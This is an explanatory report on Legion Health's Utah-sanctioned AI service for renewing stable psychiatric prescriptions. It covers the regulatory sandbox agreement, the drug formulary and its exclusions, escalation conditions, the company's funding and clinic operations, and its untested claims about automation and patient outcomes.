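# Legion Health and its AI service for renewing psychiatric prescriptions in Utah

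## What is Legion Health, and what has Utah allowed it to do?

Legion Health is a San Francisco company that runs an online psychiatric clinic in Texas. In March 2026 Utah agreed to a 12-month period in which the company's artificial intelligence (AI) may renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. The agreement covers patients who are doing well on a drug that a clinician has prescribed and who want to stay on the same dose. The AI may not diagnose anyone, start a new drug or change a dose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* on 2 December 2026 that the company planned to open the service by the end of the year.

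Legion's agreement with Utah is the state's second on AI prescription renewals. The first went to a company called Doctronic, whose system handles about 190 general medicines for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure. Legion's system covers only psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), which negotiated both agreements, Legion's patients are told that AI is involved, prove who they are and what they take, and answer a few questions about how they are doing. The renewal then goes to their pharmacy unless something looks wrong, in which case it goes to a clinician. For the first 250 requests, a clinician checks every case before the pharmacy receives anything.

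On the company's Y Combinator profile page, *Legion Health*, the founders describe the Utah service as a middle stage between a clinic that uses AI for paperwork and "fully autonomous care in well-scoped pathways". They chose renewals because the task is repetitive and narrow but still counts as medical care.

### Refills and renewals

A prescription in the United States usually comes with a fixed number of refills. A prescription for 30 daily tablets with five refills lasts about six months, and the patient can collect each month's supply without anyone reconsidering the treatment. Once the refills run out or the prescription expires (in most states, a year after its date), the pharmacy ordinarily needs a new authorization from a licensed prescriber. A new authorization for the same drug at the same dose is called a renewal.

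Legion, the press and Utah officials use both "refill" and "renewal" for the AI's intended task, but "refill" makes it sound more clerical than it is. When a pharmacy dispenses a refill left on a prescription, it carries out a decision that a clinician has already made. A renewal is a new decision that the patient should keep taking the drug, and Utah has agreed to let Legion's AI make that decision.

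Antidepressant prescriptions need many renewals because people take the drugs for a long time. Doctors commonly advise patients to continue for at least six months after their depression lifts, and people who have had several episodes may continue for years. Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability, and the depression may return, so even a patient whose illness hasn't changed can be harmed by running out of tablets while waiting for an authorization.

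When renewing a prescription, a clinician has to check that the original decision still holds. The drug may have stopped working. The patient may have started another medicine that interacts with it, or begun to have suicidal thoughts. Some people who take an antidepressant turn out to have bipolar disorder, and for them the drug can trigger mania. OAIP's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written about Doctronic, lists a new bipolar diagnosis and a recent pregnancy among the facts that a patient may not volunteer. Both may appear in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), which contains diagnoses, notes and test results, but a dispensing record would include neither because it shows only what pharmacies have supplied and when.

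OAIP describes primary-care practices where renewal requests collect in a queue and a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. It acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how thorough these reviews are. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is using it, and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill is limited to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed.

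OAIP used these comparisons to argue against holding Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. OAIP set up the pilot it was judging, which is a reason for some caution, but it is fairly candid in the memorandum about where the comparison fails. Up-to-date information about a patient matters most in long-term treatment. An emergency doctor or a local pharmacist can also talk to the patient face to face, which partly makes up for a missing file.

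Legion's founders write that patients who are stable on a drug that works can still have to wait days or weeks, book and pay for a visit, and then chase the pharmacy to get it renewed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis of the Doctronic pilot in the health-policy journal *JAMA Health Forum*, also lists cost and a shortage of clinicians as obstacles to renewal.

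### The drugs on the list

The agreement is about maintenance medications, drugs that a person takes for months or years to keep a condition under control. In Legion's case, the typical example is a daily antidepressant. The term also applies outside psychiatry; Select Health, a Utah insurer, uses it for medicines that its members take regularly for asthma or diabetes.

In Utah's pilots, the formulary is the list of drugs that the AI may renew. Requests for any other drug must go to a clinician. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs on Legion's formulary. Five are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs): fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft), escitalopram, citalopram and paroxetine. Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to one another and then reabsorb it. SSRIs slow this reuptake, so more serotonin stays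 between the cells. They usually take several weeks to work, and researchers still don't fully understand why they relieve depression.

Three more drugs on the list, venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine and duloxetine, act on both serotonin and another chemical messenger, noradrenaline. The other five are the antidepressants bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine, and the anxiety drugs buspirone and hydroxyzine.

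None of the 13 drugs is a controlled substance, which is a drug that the law restricts because people may misuse it or become dependent on it. Federal law sorts controlled substances into schedules and restricts their refills. A pharmacy may not refill a prescription for a stimulant such as Adderall, and it may refill one for a benzodiazepine such as Xanax at most five times within six months. Benzodiazepines are common treatments for anxiety, and stimulants are common treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so many psychiatric patients take a drug that Legion's AI cannot renew.

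Besides controlled substances, TechRepublic lists exclusions for antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and any drug that needs new laboratory work or heart monitoring for safe renewal. Lithium has little potential for abuse, but its effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so clinicians rely on regular blood tests to keep patients in the safe range. On-screen questions cannot replace those tests. The drugs that remain on Legion's list are widely used and, for most patients, need no routine laboratory monitoring.

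Legion says on its Y Combinator page that it was the first company authorized to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications, but according to the *JAMA Health Forum* analysis, Doctronic's earlier list already included drugs for depression. The founders make a narrower claim further down the page that fits the record better. They say that Legion is, to their knowledge, the first mental health company with permission to let AI provide medical care.

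### Who may normally prescribe

Psychiatrists are physicians who specialize in mental illness, but any licensed physician may prescribe an antidepressant, and family doctors write a large share of these prescriptions. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, may also prescribe psychiatric drugs, though some states require them to have an agreement with a physician. Most psychologists and other therapists cannot prescribe, so their patients may have to see someone else for medication.

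All of these prescribers hold a license, and software does not. The law firm Dinsmore, writing about Doctronic in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, identified this as the chief legal concern, because the law reserves clinical judgment and prescribing for licensed professionals. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah officials had waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signaled that it did not plan to intervene. A state can relax only its own rules, so the pilots also depend on the FDA not intervening.

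### The two Utah agencies and their agreement with Legion

The Utah legislature created OAIP in May 2024 as part of the state's Department of Commerce. OAIP studies how people in Utah use AI, recommends changes to state law, and runs a program in which companies can test products under agreed limits. Each company with a prescription pilot sends OAIP a monthly report.

The Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) is part of the same department. Under Utah's *Division of Professional Licensing Act*, it administers and enforces the state's licensing laws for occupations and professions, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. It is therefore the body that could ordinarily act against a company whose software issued prescriptions.

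A regulatory mitigation agreement is a contract in which Utah suspends enforcement of named rules for one company, for a limited time and on set conditions. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) limits the first term to 12 months, permits up to two extensions of 12 months each, and lets OAIP end an agreement at any time and for any reason. According to OAIP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Legion, that agency is DOPL.

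The underlying rule stays in force for everyone else. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, Doctronic received a one-year exemption from enforcement of professional licensing rules, but every other law, including those on health privacy and cybersecurity, still applied to it. OAIP says it makes such agreements mainly to collect evidence. A pilot is supposed to help the state decide whether to change a rule written before this technology existed, and what a new version should contain.

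### Dates

- **2021:** Legion Health starts up in San Francisco and joins Y Combinator's summer group of companies.
- **Mid-March 2026:** Legion and Utah sign the agreement.
- **About 27 March 2026:** Legion announces it in the press. The company's Y Combinator page links to a *New York Post* article of that date.
- **About the start of April 2026:** Utah publishes the agreement. TechRepublic, writing on 8 April, put this in the previous week.
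- **2 December 2026:** Legion announces a $17 million Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture capital, and says that it plans to launch in Utah by the end of the year. The round took its total funding above $23 million, as Pennic (2026) also reported in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*.

Utah and Legion signed the agreement some weeks before it appeared online and the wider press took it up in April. Many accounts give April as the month Utah approved the service. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, titled its 3 April entry *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions*. Tangermann wrote in *AI Psychiatrist*, published that month on the technology site Futurism, that Legion "has been approved".

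OAIP and DOPL approved the pilot in the sense that they reviewed a proposal and signed an agreement. Under the statute, taking part is not a state endorsement or approval, and OAIP repeats this in its fact sheet on Legion. So Utah has not certified the AI as safe or effective.

Signing the agreement did not start the service either. Under OAIP's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an agreement takes effect on signing or on a later date that the parties choose, and the company may deploy its product after that. Doctronic's pilot period began in October 2025, but its AI did not start renewing prescriptions until January 2026. Legion's gap has been longer. In their launch post, Legion's founders described the AI as working "in production", which may be one reason people thought the service was running in the spring, but they also invited readers to join a waitlist in the same post.

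## Who built the company, and how does its psychiatric clinic work?

Yash Patel, Daniel Wilson and Arthur MacWaters, who were roommates at Princeton University, founded Legion Health in 2021. Patel, the chief executive, came from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress. He worked there on how Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs mainly for older and poorer Americans, pay for care. MacWaters, the president, had been a consultant at McKinsey. Wilson, the chief technology officer, writes in the job ad *Founding Engineer* that he researched deep learning and then led a project at Microsoft connecting two of its tools for automating office work.

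The three joined the Summer 2021 group at Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies a small investment and a few months of coaching in return for shares. Garry Tan, who runs the accelerator, is Legion's main contact there and has featured its software on Y Combinator's YouTube channel.

None of the founders presents himself as a clinician, so the company has needed others for medical judgment. Kamlesh Sisodiya was its medical director by 2022, and its advisers include Madhukar Trivedi, a professor of psychiatry at UT Southwestern in Dallas. In mid-2026 the company was advertising for a chief medical officer. Kim writes in *Utah let an AI prescribe Prozac without a doctor*, an article on a recruitment site, that this person would be responsible for the company's standards for assessment, medication, follow-up and escalation. Kim doesn't report whether the position was new.

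### The first business

Legion began by selling the working hours of therapists and psychiatrists to other companies, and had no patients of its own (Rumage, 2022, *Legion Health Gets $2M to Expand Access to Mental Health Care*). Online mental health companies had multiplied during the Covid-19 pandemic and were struggling to recruit, while clinicians who already had jobs told Legion they would take on another 20 to 30 hours a week. Legion signed up more than 800 of them across all 50 states as hourly freelancers. Its software booked client companies' patients into gaps in the clinicians' calendars under the client's branding, so many of those patients may never have seen Legion's name.

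For a client, Legion did much the same job as a staffing agency, with better scheduling software. Wilson objected to the idea that it was "just a smarter staffing company" in the company's announcement, published as My TechDecisions' *Y Combinator-Backed Legion Health Secures $2M* (2022).

By the summer of 2024, Legion had opened its own clinic. The founders announced it in a Y Combinator launch post, a copy of which is dated 29 July 2024. That October, *Legion Health Raises $6.3M to Fuel AI-Powered Digital Psychiatry Practice* (Pennic, 2024) reported the company's explanation that the problems of delivering mental health care called for a more direct approach than a marketplace. Patel said the earlier business had taught the founders what clinicians' working lives were like.

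Money may also have played a part in the change, though Legion has not given it as a reason. Legion's clients were mostly technology-based health companies, a kind of company that often relied on venture capital. Parsers VC, a database of start-up investments, lists a 2022 news report that funding for mental health companies fell by 60% in the first quarter of that year.

### The money, round by round

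Legion has raised money at least four times. The 2022 and 2024 rounds paid for the marketplace and then the clinic. In January 2026 a South Korean firm, ZDVC, invested an undisclosed amount, according to VentureSquare's *ZDVC invests in Legion Health, a remote mental health clinic*. The $17 million Series A followed in December. The names of most of the 2024 investors in this table come from *Legion Health Analysis*, an Extruct AI database entry.

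| Announced | Round | Amount | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Seed | $2 million | Y Combinator ($125,000 of the total), UpHonest Capital, Soma Capital and individuals |
| October 2024 | Seed | $6.3 million | Alumni Ventures, Y Combinator, Acequia Capital, Soma Capital and individuals |
| January 2026 | Pre-Series A | Undisclosed | ZDVC, Y Combinator, Next Coast Ventures |
| December 2026 | Series A | $17 million | Nava Ventures (lead), Y Combinator, Alumni Ventures and earlier investors |

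Several of the individuals know the business well, including Ravi Shah, the chief innovation officer of Columbia University's psychiatry department, and Erica Johnson, a co-founder of Modern Health, which sells mental health benefits to employers.

Published figures for Legion's total funding are inconsistent. Parsers VC lists $8.3 million, the sum of the two seed rounds. In an earlier version of its *Founding Engineer* ad, Legion wrote that it had raised $6 million in total and still had $3 million in the bank. Legion must have written that version after the $6.3 million round, because it mentions a technical standard released in November 2024. The $6.3 million was most likely a running total that included the $2 million from 2022.

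On that reading the December figures add up, since $6.3 million and $17 million make $23.3 million and the company reports "more than $23 million". It is less clear how the January 2026 investment fits in. By the spring the total usually given was $7 million, as in DistilINFO's *AI Now Prescribes Mental Health Drugs in Utah* (2026), and adding $17 million to that gives $24 million. Legion hasn't explained this, but part of the January money may have been a loan that later turned into Series A shares, in which case the two figures overlap.

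Other sources disagree more widely about Legion's funding. The job site Simplify gives a total of $2.1 million on a page that also mentions the $6.3 million round. Kim wrote in mid-2026 that Legion had raised over $20 million, months before it announced the Series A. Start-ups often announce a round well after investors commit, so Kim may have been right, and the $7 million in that spring's press may have been going out of date. VentureSquare describes Next Coast Ventures as an existing investor, but The Asia Business Daily's *ZD Ventures Makes Pre-Series A Investment in U.S. Telehealth Clinic "Legion Health"* describes it as a new one.

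US companies that raise money privately usually have to file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission stating the value of the securities they sold. Legion's filings, if complete, would resolve most of the uncertainty about how much it has raised. Until someone compiles them, the company's own December total is the best figure available.

### From booking to follow-up

Legion's clinic treats adults in Texas by video. According to its listing on Zocdoc, a site for booking medical appointments, the clinic sees people with depression, anxiety, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and sleep problems. The Utah service would accept a much narrower group of patients.

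A new patient books online and enters their insurance details. The clinic then checks that the policy is active and covers psychiatric visits, and collects the patient's history and consent forms. Legion uses software for most of this work, which staff at an ordinary practice do by phone and on insurers' websites. Pennic reported in 2024 that the software also suggested appointment times and used intake forms and messages to identify the patients with the most complex needs. Identifying these patients is closer to medicine than to office work, because a mistake could make someone who is in danger wait behind people who are fairly well.

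Legion Health describes its clinicians' work in a job ad, *Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner (PMHNP)*. Most of the clinicians it describes are nurse practitioners with specialist training in psychiatry. They assess the patient, take a medical history, judge the risk of harm, and offer medication with some brief psychotherapy. The first appointment lasts an hour and later ones half an hour. Each clinician works with a supervising psychiatrist, whom Legion finds and pays. Unlike the AI in Utah, the clinicians may prescribe controlled substances, and Legion says it gives them objective diagnostic tools for doing so responsibly.

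Legion employs these clinicians directly, whereas its earlier marketplace used freelancers. The company offers them $120,000 to $230,000 a year, pays for their malpractice insurance and fills their schedules. It also gets them credentialed, which means getting each insurer to accept their license and training so that it will pay for their visits. In their Y Combinator launch post, the founders said they also hire directly so they can try out new software quickly in their own clinic.

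In one of its engineering job ads, Legion Health told applicants that its team released several new features a day directly to patients and clinicians. That pace is normal for a software company and probably harmless for appointment reminders. It would be more worrying for software that looks for signs of risk in visit transcripts, which Wilson lists among the company's projects in the same ad.

After the visit, the clinician sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Sometimes the insurer won't pay for a drug until the clinic explains why the patient needs it, a step called prior authorization. Someone has to notice the request, find the patient's notes, fill in the insurer's form and keep checking for a reply, and the patient may be without the drug in the meantime. The pharmacy may also be out of stock or have a question about the dose. Legion handles these tasks and billing so that its clinicians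 don't have to.

To bill for a visit, the clinic sends the insurer a claim, which is a coded description of the visit. The insurer either pays a fee agreed in advance, minus the patient's share, or rejects the claim, in which case the clinic has to correct it or appeal. Between appointments, the clinic sends reminders, answers messages and arranges the next visit. In January 2026 VentureSquare reported an average of 5.3 visits per patient.

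In the July 2024 launch post, the founders wrote that most patients saw a clinician within a week, paid $30 or less out of pocket and could collect their medication within 24 hours. VentureSquare later reported that care could begin the day after registration. These are the company's figures, and it has not published the distribution behind them, so "most patients" could mean 55% or 95%.

### Why psychiatrists refuse insurance

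The $30 depends on insurance, and the founders wrote in the same post that only about half of US psychiatrists accept commercial health insurance, compared with over 90% of other specialists. They also wrote that less than 20% of psychiatrists accept new patients, and that the median wait for a first in-person appointment is more than 60 days.

Their explanation is mostly about overhead. A psychiatrist who takes insurance has to accept the insurer's fee and pay staff to schedule patients, bill the insurer and dispute rejected claims. One who takes only private payment can set their own fee and skip most of that work. Because there are too few psychiatrists, many can fill their week with patients who pay for themselves.

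Suppose that an insurer pays $150 for a follow-up visit, the clinician's time costs $100, and administration costs $40. The practice keeps $10. If software brings administration down to $10, the practice keeps $40 on exactly the same fee, and patients it would once have turned away become worth treating. (The numbers are invented, but real margins can be thin enough for the same thing to happen.)

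This is the best argument for Legion's clinic, and it doesn't require AI to make any medical decisions. But the fee itself may be too low. VentureSquare reported that Legion planned to negotiate better rates with insurers, which suggests that paperwork isn't the whole problem. Savings at the clinic also may not lower what patients pay, because their share of the bill depends on their insurance plan. Patients gain mainly if the clinic uses the money to treat more of them.

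Other start-ups are also applying AI to psychiatry. Blossom Health raised $20 million for an AI "copilot", and by March 2026 hundreds of clinicians were using it to treat more than 10,000 patients in several states, according to *Blossom Health raises $20 million to bring an AI 'copilot' to psychiatry* (Lazarus, 2026).

### Northstar and the 95% claim

Northstar is Legion's own software for running the clinic. According to Pennic's December 2026 article, it combines clinical records, insurance checks, scheduling, pharmacy contact and long-term patient tracking, and the Texas clinic now runs entirely on it. A typical practice buys separate programs for medical records, scheduling and billing, and its staff move information between them.

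AI agents carry out much of the work in Northstar. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that can use other software as well as write text. Legion's engineering ads do not name Northstar, but they describe a system with the same job. That system keeps an up-to-date record of where each patient is in the process. An event such as a cancelled visit or a rejected claim triggers the next task. An agent then reads the relevant information and acts, perhaps by sending a message or filling in a form, and tries again if the step fails. Staff can see what the agent did and take over.

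Pennic writes that Legion built Northstar from the ground up, but the language models appear to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the ads list as suppliers. Legion itself built the patient database, the rules for each task and the connections to insurers and pharmacies. The founders argue that competitors will find these hard to copy.

On its Y Combinator page, the company says its platform automates 95% of the administrative work needed to deliver care, but it doesn't specify what the percentage measures. It could be the share of tasks that software finishes without human help, or the share of working hours saved compared with an ordinary clinic. It could also include tasks where the AI prepares a draft that a person checks and sends.

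The share of tasks that software automates can be much larger than the share of working time it saves. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 administrative tasks in a week. Software completes 950 of them, all reminders and simple insurance checks that would each have taken someone two minutes. The other 50 are disputed claims and missing authorizations, which take 40 minutes each. The clinic has automated 95% of its tasks but saved 1,900 of 3,900 minutes, just under half.

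The main evidence for the claim is Legion's statement that its agents support more than 2,000 patients with one human support lead. That ratio is impressive if accurate, but it may leave out billing specialists, contractors and the engineers who step in when an agent gets stuck, and clinicians may be doing some of the office work. The patient count is also probably rough. Legion gave the same figure when its yearly revenue was a little over $1 million and in a December 2025 hiring notice, around the time its other ads put revenue at more than $3 million.

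The 95% figure would not be hard to check. Wilson wants engineers to make every agent action and human override auditable. If those records exist, an outside reviewer could take all the tasks from a random week, count how many needed a person, and time the ones that did. The reviewer would also need to count mistakes, since an agent can file a claim in seconds, but if it is rejected, someone can spend an hour on it later. It would be more useful to compare paid administrative hours per 100 visits before and after the move to Northstar. Legion has published neither that comparison nor the results of such a review.

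### How many patients, and do they get better?

On 2 December 2026, Constantin reported that Legion had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. That number probably includes everyone the clinic has ever seen, while the earlier figure of 2,000 seems to include only patients in care at one time.

Even so, the figure of 10,000 patients treated is hard to reconcile with the company's visit counts. Legion reported more than 20,000 visits in an ad for clinicians that it updated after Utah's authorization, and Kim reported 25,000 in mid-2026. At an average of 5.3 visits per patient, 25,000 visits would mean about 4,700 patients, and 10,000 patients would mean about 53,000 visits. The clinic may have grown very fast in the second half of the year, newer patients may have had only a visit or two so far, or "treated" may include people whom the average left out.

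Legion reported annual recurring revenue of $4.2 million in the clinician ad, about four times the previous year's level, and Kim later put it at $5 million. Companies usually calculate this figure by scaling up a recent month's income to a full year. The measure suits subscriptions better than a clinic that bills for each visit, because patients can stop coming.

Legion has published no data on whether its patients get better. It claims "measurably better care" in the clinician ad and describes its patient satisfaction and retention as industry-leading, but gives no figures for any of these. In the 2024 launch post, the founders wrote that most patients' mental health improves, also without evidence.

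The closest thing to public evidence is the clinic's rating on Zocdoc, which was 4.83 out of 5 from 1,025 reviews. Patients who like a clinic are more likely to keep going, but the rating doesn't show that anyone's depression improved. The separate scores for waiting time and bedside manner were both 3.67, oddly far below the overall rating. Many of the reviews share wording. At least four contain the phrase "I leave feeling a little more grounded", and two others are identical except for the clinician's name. Zocdoc says every review comes from a patient who has dealt with the practice, but whatever the reason for the repetition, the reviews shouldn't count as a thousand independent opinions.

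Legion could collect better evidence fairly easily. Many clinics ask patients to fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that scores depression from 0 to 27, at the start of treatment and at later visits. Legion could publish the average change after three and six months, the share of patients who recovered, and the share who dropped out before their progress could be measured. The results would show how its patients were doing before the company gave software more of the medical work. Without a comparison group, they wouldn't prove that Legion's methods caused any improvement, since some people with depression recover anyway.

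### From AI-supported clinic to autonomous care

The founders' plan has three phases. The Texas clinic is the first, and the Utah service is the second, in which clinicians would deal only with exceptions and harder cases. In the third, the AI would handle more kinds of care on its own, within fixed limits and under continuous auditing, and would have to pass some cases to a clinician.

They argue that the clinic had to come first because it gave them patient records, clinicians who could take over difficult cases, and daily experience of what goes wrong. This is reasonable, since a company that had never handled a prior authorization would probably design a worse renewal service. But running a clinic's paperwork well is weak evidence that an AI can judge whether someone should stay on an antidepressant, and Legion has published no outcomes from the first phase that might provide stronger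 evidence.

The company's view of what AI is for seems to have changed. In the earlier engineering ad, Wilson complained about start-ups that were trying to automate diagnosis and even clinicians. "Diagnostics aren't the bottleneck," he wrote. "Operations are." The December 2025 hiring notice made the same point. But in a later version of the *Founding Engineer* ad, he was recruiting engineers to build AI that would also help during the visit, with possible diagnoses, treatment plans and decisions about medication. On its Y Combinator page, the company now talks of cutting the cost of clinical labor and moving the industry's economics "from humans to tokens", the units of text that AI suppliers charge for.

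The market Legion describes in its pitch has also grown. In 2024 the founders estimated the unmet need for psychiatric care at about $25 billion a year, based on 10 million Americans at $2,500 each. In the recent ad for clinicians, Legion describes a worldwide market of $2.15 trillion. That figure makes sense only if psychiatry is a starting point for medicine in general, which is how the company describes it. Patel called the Utah pilot "the beginning of something much bigger than refills", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

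The founders have not published a timetable for the third phase, named the next task they want to automate, or said what results from Utah would persuade them to slow down.

Legion also wants to enter more states. To open its ordinary clinic in a new state, it needs clinicians licensed there and contracts with local insurers. Getting these is slow but familiar work. To offer AI renewals, it also needs the state's permission, and few states have a program like Utah's through which to request it.

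In January 2026, Legion planned to expand the clinic to California and New York, according to VentureSquare. By mid-2026 it was recruiting nurse practitioners in Utah as well as Texas, and told applicants it planned to grow tenfold within a year through a national rollout. Kim reports that MacWaters promised the AI service "nationwide 2026". As of early December, Legion had not yet opened the service in Utah.

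## What happens between a patient's request and the pharmacy?

Legion and Utah have described most of the planned service, which Pennic calls the Mental Health Refill Autopilot. The patient has to request the renewal. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, saw a drawback in the same arrangement at Doctronic. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), he said that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and that the pharmacy may then ask their usual prescriber for a renewal anyway.

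### Sign-up and identity checks

A patient would first subscribe through Legion for $19 a month. Legion has to tell them they are dealing with generative AI, and they have to opt in. They can ask for a clinician at any time.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires Doctronic to give its name and contact details and disclose that it uses AI once a user asks for a renewal, before the AI discusses the request any further. A notice at the end would be of little use, because the patient would already have told the software about their health. Legion also gives its notice early, before the patient opts in.

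The patient then shows a government ID, such as a driver's license, and takes a selfie. Pennic describes the selfie check as biometric, which normally means software compares the face with the photo on the ID. The patient also has to prove that they already have a prescription. *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, Hart's article for the technology site The Verge, gives a photo of the label or pill bottle as an example of acceptable proof.

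A pharmacy label normally shows the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the directions and the prescriber. Legion can compare the name with the ID and the drug with its formulary. But the label shows only what the pharmacy dispensed on the day it filled the prescription. If a doctor has since cut the dose from 100 mg to 50 mg, the patient may still have the old bottle, and a photo of it would look valid. Recent pharmacy records would probably show the change, but Legion hasn't said whether it will check them for every request.

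### Who is eligible?

Patients must live in Utah and be in the state when they use the service, according to TechRepublic's account of the signed agreement. American states generally treat a remote appointment as taking place where the patient is, so Utah can't relax the rules for a resident who is away at college in Idaho. The Utah service will probably accept only adults, as the Texas clinic does, though neither TechRepublic nor Hart gives a minimum age.

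The patient must be stable and want the same drug at the same dose. Hart, who also cites the agreement, reports that it excludes anyone whose drug or dose changed recently and anyone who has been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

Hart doesn't report how many weeks count as recent. Antidepressants work slowly, so a person whose dose was raised can't tell after 10 days whether the new dose suits them, but probably can after three months.

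A hospital stay is easier to define, but the AI may have to rely on the patient to report it. On its Y Combinator page, Legion says it will ground its safety review in "medication and chart context". Legion has charts for its Texas patients, but most of its first users in Utah will probably be new to the company and have their records at a family doctor's practice or a hospital. Legion could request those records with the patient's consent. It hasn't explained whether it will, or what the AI should do if they don't arrive.

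Patients who renew through the AI must check in with a healthcare provider after 10 refills or six months, whichever comes first, according to Hart. For most people the limit will be six months, since they would get through about six refills in that time with a 30-day supply, or two with a 90-day supply. Only patients who collect smaller quantities, as some do when a doctor is worried about an overdose, would reach 10 refills first. Someone who collects tablets weekly would need to check in after 10 weeks.

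The required visit can be in person or remote, with a clinician licensed in Utah, according to OAIP's answers on the refill pilots. The service could therefore spare patients appointments needed only for renewals, but they would still see a clinician about twice a year.

### How many drugs are on the formulary?

Published counts of the drugs range from five to "roughly 20". TechRepublic names 13, from fluoxetine to hydroxyzine, but introduces them with the word "including", so there may be others. Its list includes two slow-release forms of bupropion, SR and XL, which would bring the count to 14 if counted separately. Hart reports 15 and names five, all on TechRepublic's list.

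Most likely, the agreement has 15 entries and TechRepublic left one out, perhaps another form of a drug it had already named. OAIP's lower figure of roughly 20 describes the shortest formulary among three companies' pilots (Doctronic, Legion and August AI), and may be a loose rounding of Legion's 15.

The December figure is harder to explain. Pennic writes that the service covers "specifically" fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, venlafaxine XR and duloxetine. These may have been examples in the company's announcement that the article presented as a full list. Or Legion may have decided to start with fewer drugs than Utah permits, which would be sensible. According to OAIP, each signed agreement contains the full formulary, which determines what the AI may renew. Legion may still offer fewer drugs on the first day, so a patient who takes mirtazapine should check before paying for a subscription.

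The form of a drug matters as well as its name. Patients usually take bupropion SR twice a day and XL once a day, and too large a dose at one time can cause a seizure. TechRepublic lists venlafaxine only as XR, the extended-release version. A patient who takes ordinary venlafaxine tablets may therefore have to renew the prescription elsewhere, even though the active ingredient is the same.

### Why some drugs are excluded

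As a general rule, OAIP is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. It hasn't published a reason for each drug on Legion's exclusion list, but the usual medical reasons for excluding them are well known.

| Excluded drugs | Main reasons for caution |
|---|---|
| Controlled substances, including stimulants for ADHD | People may misuse them, become dependent or sell them, and federal law restricts refills |
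| Benzodiazepines and hypnotics (sleeping pills) | Many cause dependence. Stopping a benzodiazepine suddenly can cause seizures, and combining one with opioids or alcohol can stop a person's breathing |
| Antipsychotics | They can cause diabetes, weight gain and lasting involuntary movements, so clinicians need to examine and test the patient |
| Clozapine, an antipsychotic that the agreement names separately | It can destroy white blood cells that fight infection, so patients need blood counts |
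| Lithium | Besides having a narrow safe range, it can damage the kidneys and thyroid |
| Valproate | It can damage the liver and cause serious birth defects |
| Any other drug that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's rhythm) for safe renewal | The AI can't carry out the test |

Some of these rows overlap, since benzodiazepines are already controlled substances and clozapine is an antipsychotic. The repetition is harmless and leaves less room for argument about a particular drug.

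The exclusions also depend partly on how doctors classify a drug. The service excludes hypnotics but covers trazodone, which doctors often prescribe in low doses for sleep. Trazodone presumably qualifies because it is officially an antidepressant.

A few of the permitted drugs require monitoring in some patients. Citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses, so the FDA advises a maximum of 40 mg a day, or 20 mg for people over 60. Software can easily enforce that limit if it knows the patient's age and dose. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, which is harder to monitor because the patient may feel nothing. Nau raised a similar problem with Doctronic, whose AI can renew the blood pressure drug lisinopril but, unlike a pharmacist, can't take a reading. Legion could ask patients for a recent measurement, but many won't have one.

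### The safety questions

The patient first proves their identity and that they have a prescription. According to Hart, the AI will then ask about symptoms, side effects and whether the drug is working, as well as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. If the answers meet the agreement's conditions, the AI may approve the renewal. For the first 250 requests, this approval is only a recommendation to the reviewing clinician.

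The AI must pass the request to a clinician if it finds any of the following. Most of the list comes from TechRepublic's account of the agreement, with some details from Pennic, OAIP and Legion.

- Suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm.
- Signs of mania, a period of abnormally high energy and poor judgment, or of hypomania, its milder form.
- Pregnancy, or a change related to it.
- Severe side effects, or another possible problem with the medication.
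- Worsening symptoms, or a drug that has stopped working.
- An ID or prescription that doesn't match the patient's other information.
- Conflicting or unclear answers.
- A case that is more complex or risky than the agreement allows, or a request outside its scope, such as one for a different dose.

A patient whose request is escalated may still be able to stay on the drug. Many people, for example, continue an antidepressant during pregnancy because a relapse can also harm the parent and the baby. The decision depends on the risks for the particular patient, and Utah has reserved it for a clinician.

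Patients can ask for human review at any time, and OAIP says they don't have to give a reason. Pharmacists can also send a case back. OAIP tells companies to count an escalation as the tool working correctly, and says it writes the agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That probably isn't entirely true of a flat subscription, because each case that reaches a clinician takes up paid time. Unless Legion charges separately for those cases, it saves money when the AI escalates less.

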